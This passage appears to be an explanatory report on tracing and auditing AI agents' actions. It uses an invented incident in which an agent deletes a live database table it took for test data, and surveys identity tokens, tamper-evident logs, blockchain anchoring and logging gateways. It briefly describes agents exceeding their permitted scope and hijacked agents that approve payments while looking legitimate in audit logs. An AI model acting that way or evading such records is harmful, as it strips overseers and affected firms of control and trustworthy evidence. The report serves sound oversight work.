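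API keys, long passwords that programs use with each other, have a similar weakness. Anyone who obtains a key can use it, and NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds that keys usually identify only a user or a device. They cannot distinguish two sessions of the same agent or link one agent's activity across different services. A request may also include the AI system's name, but an attacker could copy that.

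Part of the problem is OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a person give one service limited access to an account on another. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. But an agent may need a new permission when the person is unavailable, or may pass part of the job to another agent. Without changes to OAuth, developers end up letting the agent reuse the person's credentials or giving it a broad, permanent key.

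### What to tie to each action

*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, describes responsibility as a chain from user to agent to skill to tool to outside service, possibly with a human approval along the way. In one example, Agent A gives a task to Agent B, which uses another company's skill to call an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that the system selected the skill during the run. An auditor would find the program that made the call and might not investigate further.

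The table applies the chain to the invented incident.

| What to record | Useful entry for the deleted table | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person and firm giving the instruction | The employee's own ID and the operator's name | Who asked the agent to clear test data? |
| Agent instance | An identifier for that night's session | Which program on the shared account sent the command? |
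| Model version and settings | The exact model, instructions and tool list in use at 02:14 | Had the provider or the operator just changed something? |
| Sub-agents | An identifier for each helper and for the agent that started it | Did a helper wrongly label the table "test"? |
| Scope of authority | The databases the agent could reach and what it could do there | Did the operator let the agent delete live data? |
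| Approver | The person's ID and the exact command on the screen | Did the click at 02:13 cover this table? |

The model version is easy to overlook. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later call unsuitable. The bank had released the chatbot to only some customers and updated it since. Its investigators would need to know which version answered this customer, with which prompt templates and settings, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix.

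*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes that an agent's operator write the approved model, the list of tools and a hash of the system prompt into the agent's identity token. An auditor can use the hash, a short code computed from the prompt, to check a prompt that the operator hands over. The auditor cannot rebuild the prompt from the hash, so the operator has to keep the prompt too. If the provider changed the model without changing its name, the token would be out of date and the operator might not notice.

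### A signed delegation token

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for a person to authorise an agent that an outside service can verify. They build on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, an extension in which a company such as Google confirms a user's identity to other services. That company is called the OpenID provider. In the invented incident, their scheme would work like this:

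1. The employee logs in to the OpenID provider, which issues and signs an ID token with information about the employee. Ordinary logins already use this kind of token.
2. The employee registers the agent with the OpenID provider. An agent-ID token carries the agent's unique identifier and can include its capabilities, its limitations and its links to other AI systems. A vendor could register the agent automatically when it creates it.
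3. The employee issues and signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, which ties it to one person and one agent. It should have an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the employee has withdrawn it. It can also describe the agent's goal, limit what the agent may do, and give the address of a log.
4. The agent presents its credentials to the database service. Before granting access, the service checks that the employee's signature is genuine, that the token refers to a valid user and a properly issued agent, and that the request is within the token's limits.

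If the database service stores the tokens with its record of the deletion, an auditor can later tell whose key authorised which agent, for what purpose and until when. But the log address is optional in the proposal, so a service could check a token correctly and keep no record of it.

If the token had limited the agent to the test database, the service would have refused the 02:14 command, whatever the model called the table. A token that also covered the live database would support the provider's complaint that the operator gave the agent too much power.

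It is harder to turn an instruction such as "clear test data" into limits that a database can enforce. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's instruction into a formal rule, which the user then reviews. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write the folders for one project but not the financial ones, and the model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders. They acknowledge that the user may miss a subtle mistake in the translation. An auditor would therefore need the original instruction as well as the rule.

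A valid token shows only that somebody used the employee's key, so if the harness holds that key, it could sign a token the employee never saw. An attacker who hijacks a properly authorised agent is even harder to spot. Enterprise Security Tech, summarising guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes compromised agents that approve payments or alter contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs. Nian and colleagues point out that the scheme covers only the moment of authorisation, so an investigator still needs a separate record of what the agent did once authorised.

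The OpenID provider also poses a privacy risk. It takes part in every login, so it could track a person's agents across many services.

### Chains of agents

An agent that delegates work needs a way to pass on some of its authority. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the login standard, requires the receiving system to check every link in the chain of delegation and forbids agents from passing on more authority than they have. If the employee let Agent A read and delete test tables, A could let Agent B read them but could not give B access to live tables.

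South and colleagues describe a project-management agent, Alice, that asks an accounting agent, Bob, for financial data. Bob replies with its interpretation of the permission, such as read-only access to the amounts and vendor names in one dataset. The system logs this interpretation, and either the user or Alice approves it. The log should record who approved it, because if Alice did, no person approved that step.

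As of April 2026, no widely deployed token format carried a delegation chain that an outsider could verify, according to *AI Identity*. For now, an auditor will probably have to piece the chain together from separate logs, which may use different identifiers.

### Identifiers for agents

Chan and colleagues propose giving every instance of an AI system (roughly, one user's session with a chatbot) its own ID. The ID combines a unique identifier with information such as the deployer's name, safety documentation and earlier incidents. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history as well as facts about its model.

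Each instance, or session, of an AI model can have its own ID. This is useful because two sessions with the same model can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. If an instance creates others, its ID can be linked to theirs. Suppose a user tells an agent to run an influence campaign, and it starts a separate agent for each target. Without those links, an investigator would see many agents that seemed unrelated.

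An ID is useful only if the recipient can rely on it. Somebody could alter a genuine ID in transit, make up a false one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections guard against alteration, and a digital signature from the issuer exposes an invented ID. To prevent a genuine ID from being attached to a different agent, it must be bound to what the original agent produces. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google Cloud does something similar by tying each agent's identity to the environment where the agent runs, so that another agent cannot reuse stolen credentials.

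Chan and colleagues note that IDs could remain accessible for varying lengths of time after an instance stops. This matters for short-lived subagents. OpenClaw's register drops their entries after about an hour by default, so even a perfect identifier in the database log might no longer be traceable after that.

### The standards in late 2026

Companies already sell identity systems for agents but have not settled on a common one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that platforms increasingly issue their own agent identifiers, each in its own format. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is available, while OAuth 2.1, which the Model Context Protocol follows, is still a draft.

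NIST's work on tracing agents' actions is at an early stage. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to tie an agent's actions to human authorisation so that nobody can credibly deny them. They list existing standards that might help, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, and propose testing them in a laboratory with commercial products. Their first project would cover agents inside a company but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not help much with a dispute over a stranger's agent.

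The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a listing for a conference session about the feedback. The listing still called the laboratory project "planned". In mid-November the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments and was still inviting more, and the draft project description had not yet been released. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.) The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, also has a group working on AI identity. Standards for consumers' agents are less developed than those for companies' agents, and NIST says work on binding consumers' agents to their users' identities is in its early phases.

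### When an approval counts as a signature

In a drug company, a signature on a batch record makes a named person responsible for the decision. A click on "approve" is the nearest equivalent for an agent's action, but the operator cannot treat it as a signature unless the record shows what the person agreed to.

The record should first establish that a person clicked the button. If the agent runs under the employee's account, it may be able to click the button itself, and the log would still show the employee's name. One remedy is to send the request to a separate device, such as the employee's phone. *AI Identity* describes an existing standard, CIBA, that does this.

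The record also needs the exact approval request shown on the screen and the command the agent then ran. "Delete test data?" and "Delete table customers in the live database?" could lead to the same command, but only the second gives the approver a fair chance to catch the mistake. The request should also include any earlier refusals. In the email example from *Auditable Agents*, an approver who did not know that the first attempt was blocked could have mistaken an attempt to bypass a control for a routine message.

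The time between an approval request and the approval can show that a person did not read the request. A 250-word request takes about a minute to read, so someone who approved it after two seconds did not review it. A longer delay is only weak evidence of a review, since the person may have been doing something else.

The click is also weaker evidence of agreement if the person could only approve the deletion or abandon the whole job than if they could have limited the deletion to one table, asked a question, or passed the request to the database's owner. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording the reason for an approval and its scope. Writing a reason takes more effort than clicking, though people can learn to paste the same sentence every time.

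NIST warns that people learn to click "allow" by reflex when agents ask for approval too often. It compares this to a known attack in which criminals with a stolen password send the victim repeated login requests until the victim accepts one. South and colleagues call the same danger "prompt fatigue". Neither source reports how often people approve requests without scrutiny. Counting approvals would not show this, because someone who approves 99 requests out of 100 may be careless or may have received 99 sensible requests. An operator could test approvers by occasionally inserting a harmless request that they should refuse and recording how often they refuse it.

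Asking people to approve fewer requests should help. South and colleagues would let fixed rules handle routine requests and send only unusual or sensitive ones to a person. This works only if the requests are sorted correctly. In the invented incident, a rule that treated all deletions of "test" tables as routine would have missed the mistake if the system relied on the agent's own label for the table.

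### Recovering the author from the text

Sometimes the identifiers are gone, for instance when someone pastes text by several agents into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signature in the text. A language model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or part of one) and choosing among them, usually favouring high scores. The method shifts those scores slightly in a pattern set by the agent's secret key and the preceding text. Readers should not notice the shift, and it did not significantly change the models' accuracy on two sets of arithmetic and school maths problems. An auditor with all the keys checks which agent's pattern best fits each stretch of text and looks for the points where the best match changes.

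In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent using only the final text. Ordinary language models asked to guess which agent wrote what got 19% to 32% right. Existing watermarking methods, which also hide a signal in the text, did much better than the language models when the researchers adapted them to the task. The best of them came within 2 to 7 percentage points of the new method.

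In a second, harder experiment, the researchers had a language model read transcripts of failed jobs and name the agent at fault. When the text carried the hidden signatures and the agents' names were intact, the model was right 33% to 54% of the time. When the researchers removed the names and used the signatures to restore them, it was right about 21% to 24% of the time. The second result reflects both mistakes about who wrote what and mistakes about who was to blame. *Auditable Agents* calls it "agent-level attribution", which could be misread to mean that the method identifies the author of a passage less than a quarter of the time.

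Without the signatures, accuracy fell to between 0% and 4%, but this comparison overstates the method's advantage because every agent in the stripped transcripts was named "Agent". In a job with four agents, picking one at random would be right 25% of the time. The result is therefore far too weak to support a finding of fault, and an investigator should treat it as a lead at most.

The token results are more useful, particularly for long reports by agents from several companies. But the method assigns roughly one token in six or seven to the wrong agent, and it works only if every agent's developer installed it beforehand. Removing personal details from the text made little difference, but translating it into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. The researchers did not test whether someone could forge a signature. A command to delete a table may be only a dozen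 tokens long, which leaves little text to analyse. For the invented incident, an ordinary identifier in the database log would be cheaper and much more reliable.

### Naming an owner in advance

Even a complete chain may not lead to one responsible person or company. For example, an action might result from an employee's vague instruction, the model's misinterpretation of it, the operator's overly broad permissions, and someone's approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends deciding beforehand which roles will be accountable, such as the system's owner or the person with authority to approve, so that accountability does not depend entirely on identifying one decisive actor afterwards.

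In the invented incident, the operator could have named a manager to answer for everything the clean-up agent did, including any deletion whose approval record was incomplete. That manager would have a reason to make sure the approval system stored more than the word "approved". But this is fair only if the manager can restrict the agent's permissions and switch it off, rather than just take the blame for what it does.

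## How can later changes to the record be detected?

A complete chain of records from the employee to the deleted table proves little if somebody later rewrote it. In the invented incident, the operator runs the harness, the database and the approval system, so it could edit the records in all three before anyone asked to see them. Cryptography can let an outsider detect such edits, although it cannot stop the operator from making them.

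### A chain of four entries

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a 32-byte hash (64 hexadecimal digits). The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who keeps only a file's hash can later check whether a copy of the file has been changed.

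In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the operator's approval system had stored the full request, and the person at 02:13 had approved deleting the live table. The log might then look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Contents | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:12, employee asks agent to clear test data | none | 5b1e |
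| 2 | 02:13, person approves "delete table customers" | 5b1e | c07a |
| 3 | 02:14, agent deletes table customers | c07a | 91f4 |
| 4 | 02:15, session ends | 91f4 | 3dd2 |

If the record showed that the person had approved deleting only a test table, the operator could blame the model for going further. So someone changes "customers" to "customers_test" in entry 2. The hash of entry 2 is now e86b, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, c07a, and an auditor who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

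The editor can copy e86b into entry 3, but that changes the hash of entry 3, so it no longer matches the hash stored in entry 4. Correcting entry 4 removes the last mismatch inside the log but changes the hash of entry 4. An auditor will notice that change only if somebody else kept the old hash, 3dd2.

| Auditor's check | Entry 2 edited | Entry 3 corrected too | Entry 4 corrected too |
|---|---|---|---|
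| Entry 2 contains the hash of entry 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Entry 3 contains the hash of entry 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Entry 4 contains the hash of entry 3 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Entry 4 matches an outside copy of its hash | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Correcting a longer chain is no harder, because a program can do it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a logging format for agents, estimates that converting a record to a standard layout and hashing it takes about 0.11 milliseconds. At that speed, an editor could recompute a chain of 10,000 entries in about a second. If the operator holds the only copy, a hash chain will therefore expose an edit only when the editor fails to recompute the hashes from the changed entry onward.

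### A copy outside the operator's reach

In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed ways to certify when a document was created or last changed in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. They wanted to make it infeasible to give a document a false date, even if the timestamping service colluded with the person submitting it. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta explain that the security of a timestamping scheme depends on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values staying reliably available.

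A company called Surety has used their ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) has 2018 photographs of Haber with that day's Surety hash circled in the New York Times. A forger who recomputed Surety's chain would also have to replace the published hash in every surviving copy of the newspaper.

An AI agent's log can have a similar witness. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source recorder (the component that writes the audit trail) by the developer Brian Kuan. An outside party periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If the operator deletes a day's entries and rebuilds the chain, the new chain will have too few entries and the wrong hash. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a witness service, which gives him an interest in the argument for an outside witness. The argument is still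 sound, because a witness run by the operator proves nothing to the operator's customers.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry without seeing all the later ones. If a witness instead holds the latest hash of a 1,024-entry hash chain and an auditor wants to check only entry 2, the operator would have to hand over that entry and all 1,022 after it, some of which may concern other customers.

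To build the tree, a program hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. With the four entries above, it would combine the hashes of entries 1 and 2 into one hash, those of entries 3 and 4 into another, and those two into the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor entry 2, the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The auditor hashes entry 2, uses the two supplied hashes to compute the root, and compares it with the witness's copy, without seeing the other three entries.

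These extra hashes are called an inclusion proof, and there is one for each level of the tree. A tree of 1,024 (2¹⁰) entries has ten levels, so the proof needs ten 32-byte hashes, or 320 bytes. For about a million entries, it needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

An inclusion proof shows that an event is in the log, but not that the operator kept everything else. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) therefore requires an untrusted logger to prove both that individual events are still present and that the current log is consistent with the log auditors saw earlier. It uses a tree that makes both proofs short. The second proof is needed because the operator might add an entry today and remove it tomorrow, as *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains. Neither proof can reveal an event that never reached the recorder.

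### Whom each method asks you to trust

An operator can protect its hashes in several ways, and each relies on a different person or organisation.

| Method | How it works | Whom an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | A device or service refuses to overwrite entries | Whoever administers the storage |
| Signature | The recorder signs entries or hashes with a secret key | Whoever holds the key |
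| Timestamping authority | An outside organisation adds the time to a hash and signs both | That organisation, including its clock and its key |
| Transparency log | Another organisation adds the hash to an append-only list that outsiders can check | The organisation that runs the list |
| Public blockchain | Many independently run computers store the hash | The network, to stay available and not rewrite its history |

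Write-once storage requires trust, as do the independent administrators that the FDA recommends for drug laboratories. An administrator might collude, and Crosby and Wallach point out in their slides that write-only appliances are secure only if they work correctly. Outsiders can rarely check whether an appliance is working correctly, but anyone can recompute a hash.

Signatures add little protection against tampering by the operator. Sharif's basic procedure uses the agent's own key to sign each record, so an operator that controls the key can edit the log and sign it again. For agents with a verified identity, Sharif recommends a separate recorder with its own key. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, go further, saying that an agent that records itself "cannot, by itself, deliver non-repudiation to a third party".

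A signature is more useful when someone other than the operator also holds a copy. In the invented incident, the operator could sign the log's latest hash every minute and send the signed hash to the provider. The provider could then prove which version of the log the operator had committed to, without seeing the entries.

Transparency logs already help browsers check the certificates that identify websites. Their main weakness is a fork, in which someone keeps two versions of a log and shows one to the customer and the other to the insurer. Each version passes every internal check, so the customer and the insurer can detect the fork only by comparing what they have seen or by looking up the log's hash in the same public place.

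A public blockchain provides such a place. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, argue that it is the only one of these methods that works when the parties have not agreed in advance on somebody to trust. This helps two strangers whose agents did business with each other. Companies with a contract can name a timestamping authority in it, which the paper concedes may be cheaper and simpler. Even with a blockchain, the parties need to know which account belongs to the recorder, or the operator could later present hashes from a second account as the real ones.

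### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and tested a recorder that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and a public blockchain. It stores eight fields for each action.

| Field | Contents in the case of the deleted table |
|---|---|
| Intent | The delete command the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that the software checked, their verdicts, and the version of the policy |
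| Human approval | The approver, the text on the approver's screen, and the time |
| Execution | The exact command sent to the database |
| Effects | The database's reply, or the change that resulted |
| Context provenance | The sources the agent had used, and whether it was working in test or production |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent software, tools and skills |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent, if any, passed on the job, and with what authority |

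These fields would answer most of the questions in the invented incident. Storing intent and execution separately would show whether some software had altered the command after the model proposed it. The field that records whether the system was test or production might expose the mistake immediately, if the recorder took the value from the system's settings and not from the model's description. The schema excludes the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between providers. It also has no explicit field for the model's version.

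The recorder works in these steps:

1. It intercepts a tool call and writes the eight fields in a standard binary format, so that the same event always produces the same hash.
2. It stores the full contents separately, encrypted if the operator chooses. A small record with the hash of the contents, the tool's name and the time goes into the hash chain.
3. After every 100 events, a batch called an epoch, it builds a Merkle tree.
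4. It combines the new Merkle root, M_t, with the previous epoch's result, R_(t−1), by calculating R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t−1)). H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two values end to end.
5. It posts the 32-byte R_t to a blockchain, a step called anchoring, along with a pointer to the previous one. If somebody removes a whole epoch, the next pointer no longer matches.

Nearly all the tests used simulated streams of up to 10,000 tool calls, such as shell commands, database queries and approvals. The researchers repeated the speed tests 30 times. They also replayed five real sessions of the coding agent SWE-agent, but these contained only 38 events in total and no approvals or delegations.

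Recording one event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. The paper describes the 48 microseconds as added time, but its measurements show it is the total. Plain logging took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. In about one event in a hundred, the recorder also closed an epoch and signed a blockchain transaction, which took around 30 milliseconds. Either delay is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a model to respond.

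Anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network that processes transactions in bulk and settles them on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. The researchers estimated this by measuring the computing work of 100 transactions on a test network and assuming a price for that work. Posting directly to Ethereum would cost $6,885 at the prices they assumed.

The researchers then tested each kind of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork, with no false alarms. The hash chain alone did not detect when the final entry was edited or deleted, because no later entry contained its hash. Merkle trees caught those changes, but only anchoring detected forks.

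The perfect score is better evidence that the researchers implemented the software correctly than that it would stop attackers, because detecting these changes follows from the mathematics. The simulated editor also seems not to have recomputed the later hashes. If it had, a chain without anchoring would have caught nothing. An editor who recomputes the whole log produces a fork, so the fork test is the relevant one for a dishonest operator.

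The researchers also tested how easily an investigator could find the relevant entries. In a simulated attack, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search of the recorder's fields returned only the correct one. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and they acknowledge that a plain-text log is easier to outperform than a mature audit system. They did not test a timestamping authority or a transparency log, so the results do not show that a blockchain works better than either.

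The blockchain holds only the 32-byte hashes. To check an entry, an auditor also needs the entry itself and its inclusion proof, and the operator keeps both. If the operator loses the log, the hash proves that it existed, but nobody can recover its contents.

### After someone takes over the recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues take the limit of their guarantee from a 1999 paper on secure audit logs by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. After an attacker gains full control of the machine that runs the recorder, old entries can still be checked, but new ones may be false, because the recorder will hash and anchor an invented action just as it would a real one.

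"Old" here means old enough for a copy or a hash to have left the machine. Suppose the recorder anchored its log at 02:00 and an attacker took it over at 02:10. Changes to entries from before 02:00 would be detectable. The attacker could rewrite entries from 02:00 to 02:10 without detection unless another machine held a copy, and could write anything from 02:10 onward. More frequent anchoring shortens this gap. If an agent produces one event a second, anchoring every 100 events leaves a gap of up to 100 seconds. Anchoring every ten events cuts it to ten seconds but raises the cost for 100,000 events from $2.30 to about $23.

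An auditor may also not know when the takeover happened, which Crosby and Wallach list among their assumptions about attackers. The hashes look the same before and after, so the auditor has to date the takeover from other evidence, such as login records, before deciding which entries to believe.

A dishonest operator is harder to guard against than a hacker because it controls the recorder from the first entry. Such an operator can still record a lie, but anchoring forces it to commit to an account early. At 02:13, nobody at the company knew that the approval would matter, so nobody had a reason to falsify it. By breakfast they had a reason, but they could no longer have changed an anchored entry without detection. Drug regulators ask for contemporaneous records partly for the same reason.

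This works only if the operator anchors on schedule. An operator that learns of the deletion at 02:20, before the next anchor, could delay that anchor until it has rewritten the night's entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that someone outside the operator has to watch for late anchors.

Timing also matters for approvals. Sharif's format labels each entry as written before, during or after the action. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the format requires an entry recording the authorisation before the agent changes anything outside itself, and another entry afterwards. But the recorder assigns these labels itself, so they don't prove when an entry was written. To prove that the approval at 02:13 came before the deletion at 02:14, the operator would need a timestamp on the approval, issued by an outside party before the deletion. Sharif estimates that requesting one takes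 50 to 200 milliseconds, which is acceptable for a deletion but would slow an agent down if repeated for every file it reads.

### Competing drafts and no standard

Sharif's format is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif, whose company CyberSecAI works on AI security, published the first version in March 2026 and a second on 19 August. The second version adds optional outside timestamps and the rules on when to write an entry. It expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The IETF listed the first version as an individual document with no agreed status, and the second is still labelled a "work in progress" in its text.

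Each record must have 12 fields, including the time, the agent's identifier, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. For privacy, the format bans raw inputs and outputs and stores their hashes instead. A record for the deleted table would contain the hash of the delete command, but not the table's name. An operator that wants to keep the command has to store it in a separate system, and an auditor without access to that system could not tell what the agent deleted.

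The draft also recommends using a pseudonym or a role to identify a person who overrides the agent. An FDA inspector would expect to trace the decision to a particular person, so the operator would have to keep a protected list that links pseudonyms to names.

One of Sharif's better recommendations is to keep two copies of the log. The operator searches one for daily work. A compliance team or an outside auditor controls the other, which accepts new entries but no edits. Somebody compares the two every hour or day. An outside auditor would be more convincing, since a compliance team works for the operator.

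Several other individual drafts make similar proposals. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording whole conversations. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) and *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) adapt SCITT, an IETF design for transparency logs. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packages a session's log with a signature and a verification script. An auditor should obtain the script separately, because a dishonest operator could supply one that always reports success.

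An attempt to bring this work together has stalled. In May 2026, engineers including Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Pam Dingle of Microsoft asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on auditing agents. The group would have defined common records and a way to link them across companies (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the document's history. In September, Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of their own architecture, again as an individual draft.

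### Permanent records and the right to deletion

An agent that handles customer records will put personal data in its log. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their data. But the chain is designed to break when anyone removes an entry, so removing one to comply with the GDPR would break it too.

Sharif's solution is to replace the deleted record with a tombstone, which keeps the original's identifier, time and link to the previous entry, and adds the deletion's date and reason. The next entry no longer matches the record before it, so the tombstone also stores the original record's hash, and the auditor's software accepts the mismatch.

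A tombstone shows that a record was deleted, but not whether the deletion was justified. An operator could erase the 02:13 approval and cite a customer's privacy request as the reason. The auditor could confirm that the tombstone's hash matches the next entry, but could not verify the time or type of action it lists without the erased record. A trustworthy system would need someone independent of the operator to approve each deletion, or at least to see the request behind it.

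The other approach is to keep personal data out of the chain from the start. The Flight Recorder can encrypt the contents of each event and put only their hash in the chain. The operator can then erase the contents by destroying the key, which makes the encrypted data unreadable but leaves the chain and its anchors intact.

Separate keys also limit what an auditor sees. The recorder derives a key for each epoch from a master secret, and a key for each event from the epoch key. An operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the auditor cannot use them to read the rest. But anyone who receives an epoch key, for example through a court order, can read everything in that epoch.

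The same design complicates erasure. Deleting one event's key does not erase the event if the operator can derive the key again, so Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the operator must destroy or replace the epoch's key material. By the same logic, an operator that kept the master secret could derive the epoch key again, so it would have to re-encrypt everything it wanted to keep and then replace that secret too. Re-encryption would not break the chain, because the chain contains hashes of the unencrypted contents.

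Hashes can also reveal personal data. Sharif's draft says that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data, but someone can guess data that is short or predictable. If an entry contained only a customer's email address, anyone with a list of customers' addresses could hash each one until a result matched. The draft implicitly acknowledges this by telling companies to look for personal data "even in hashed form" when somebody asks for erasure. Adding a long random number to the contents before hashing, and destroying that number along with the key, would prevent such guessing.

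Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps data, and whether the remaining details, such as times and tool names, can still be linked to a person.

Destroying a key can also destroy evidence. If the operator erased the key to the 02:13 approval, an auditor could still prove that the entry had existed, but could not read what the person had approved. The auditor also could not tell whether somebody had altered the encrypted file, because the hash in the chain is of the unencrypted contents. An independent custodian could hold a second copy of each key and destroy it only after checking that the entry was not needed for any dispute or investigation.

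## How can anyone tell that nothing was left out?

Drug makers that wanted to hide a failed test seldom had to alter the audit trail, because they could more easily keep the test out of it. Ava's written procedure excluded trial injections from the raw data, and Hospira's analysts had a folder that the trail did not cover. A hash chain would not have helped in either case, because an event that nobody recorded does not break the chain. An auditor has to look outside the record to find such an event.

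In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's record, then made its harness write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

### How actions go missing

An agent may act through a route that the recorder does not cover, such as connecting directly to a database whose password it has. Scripts cause a similar problem, because one tool call can start a script that performs dozens of operations. In an experiment in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), an agent carried out 86% of its 1,283 actions through scripts, and the harness and gateway logs had only one entry for each script.

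The recorder may also be off, broken or badly designed. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a survey of agent projects, found no explicit trail of security events in 40% of them. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, did not record some refused tool calls. If the model requested several calls at once, or one with an argument the harness rejected, the harness saved neither the request nor the refusal. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The refused calls never ran, but an auditor may need to know that the agent attempted them.

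Finally, the operator may choose what to submit. In a case Zhao invented for teaching, a firm hands over a signed log that passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log shows four. Zhao also proves that the firm's own records can never confirm that every email was authorised. Suppose the agent sends two authorised emails one week. The next week it sends two more and an unauthorised one, which the firm leaves out of the log. The two logs look alike, so any rule that approves the first week's log will also approve the second's.

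### Recording before acting

One remedy is to send every tool call through a gateway, which checks the call and writes a record before the action runs. Aegis, the program that added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, is an example. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe how it works:

1. When the model requests a tool call, Aegis pauses the agent and extracts all the text in the call's arguments.
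2. It compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks or leaks of private data.
3. It checks the call against the operator's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.
4. It adds the decision to a signed hash chain.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' own test set. It also flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries with an "OR" condition that resembled an attack. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median delay of 53 milliseconds for a similar system, the Open Agent Passport. Delays this short are acceptable, but they don't establish that the record is complete, and blocking 48 known attacks is weak evidence that Aegis would block new ones.

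In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested completeness on a gateway called Oathpost. Oathpost writes each decision to a database and waits for confirmation that the entry is on disk before it tells the agent's software to proceed. If it cannot write the entry, it gives no decision. The agent's software then either refuses the call (failing closed) or runs it (failing open) and saves a gap marker, a note that the call ran without a decision.

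Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or cut off parts of the system in 13 ways. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision that reached the agent's side was in the log. Shaw then changed a database setting so that the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk. Over five more runs, crashes erased the log entries for seven decisions that had already been delivered. The hash chains still verified, because losing the newest entries leaves the links between the remaining ones intact.

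Failing closed means the agent stops working whenever the recorder does. Some operators will not accept that, and Oathpost fails open by default. Speed may also be a problem for large operators. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's log handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second, which is plenty for one agent but perhaps not for thousands.

An entry written before an action also doesn't prove that the action happened. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests had a recorded decision but never got an answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the agent's software would have stopped waiting. The recorder therefore needs to write a second entry with the result.

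### Closing the other routes

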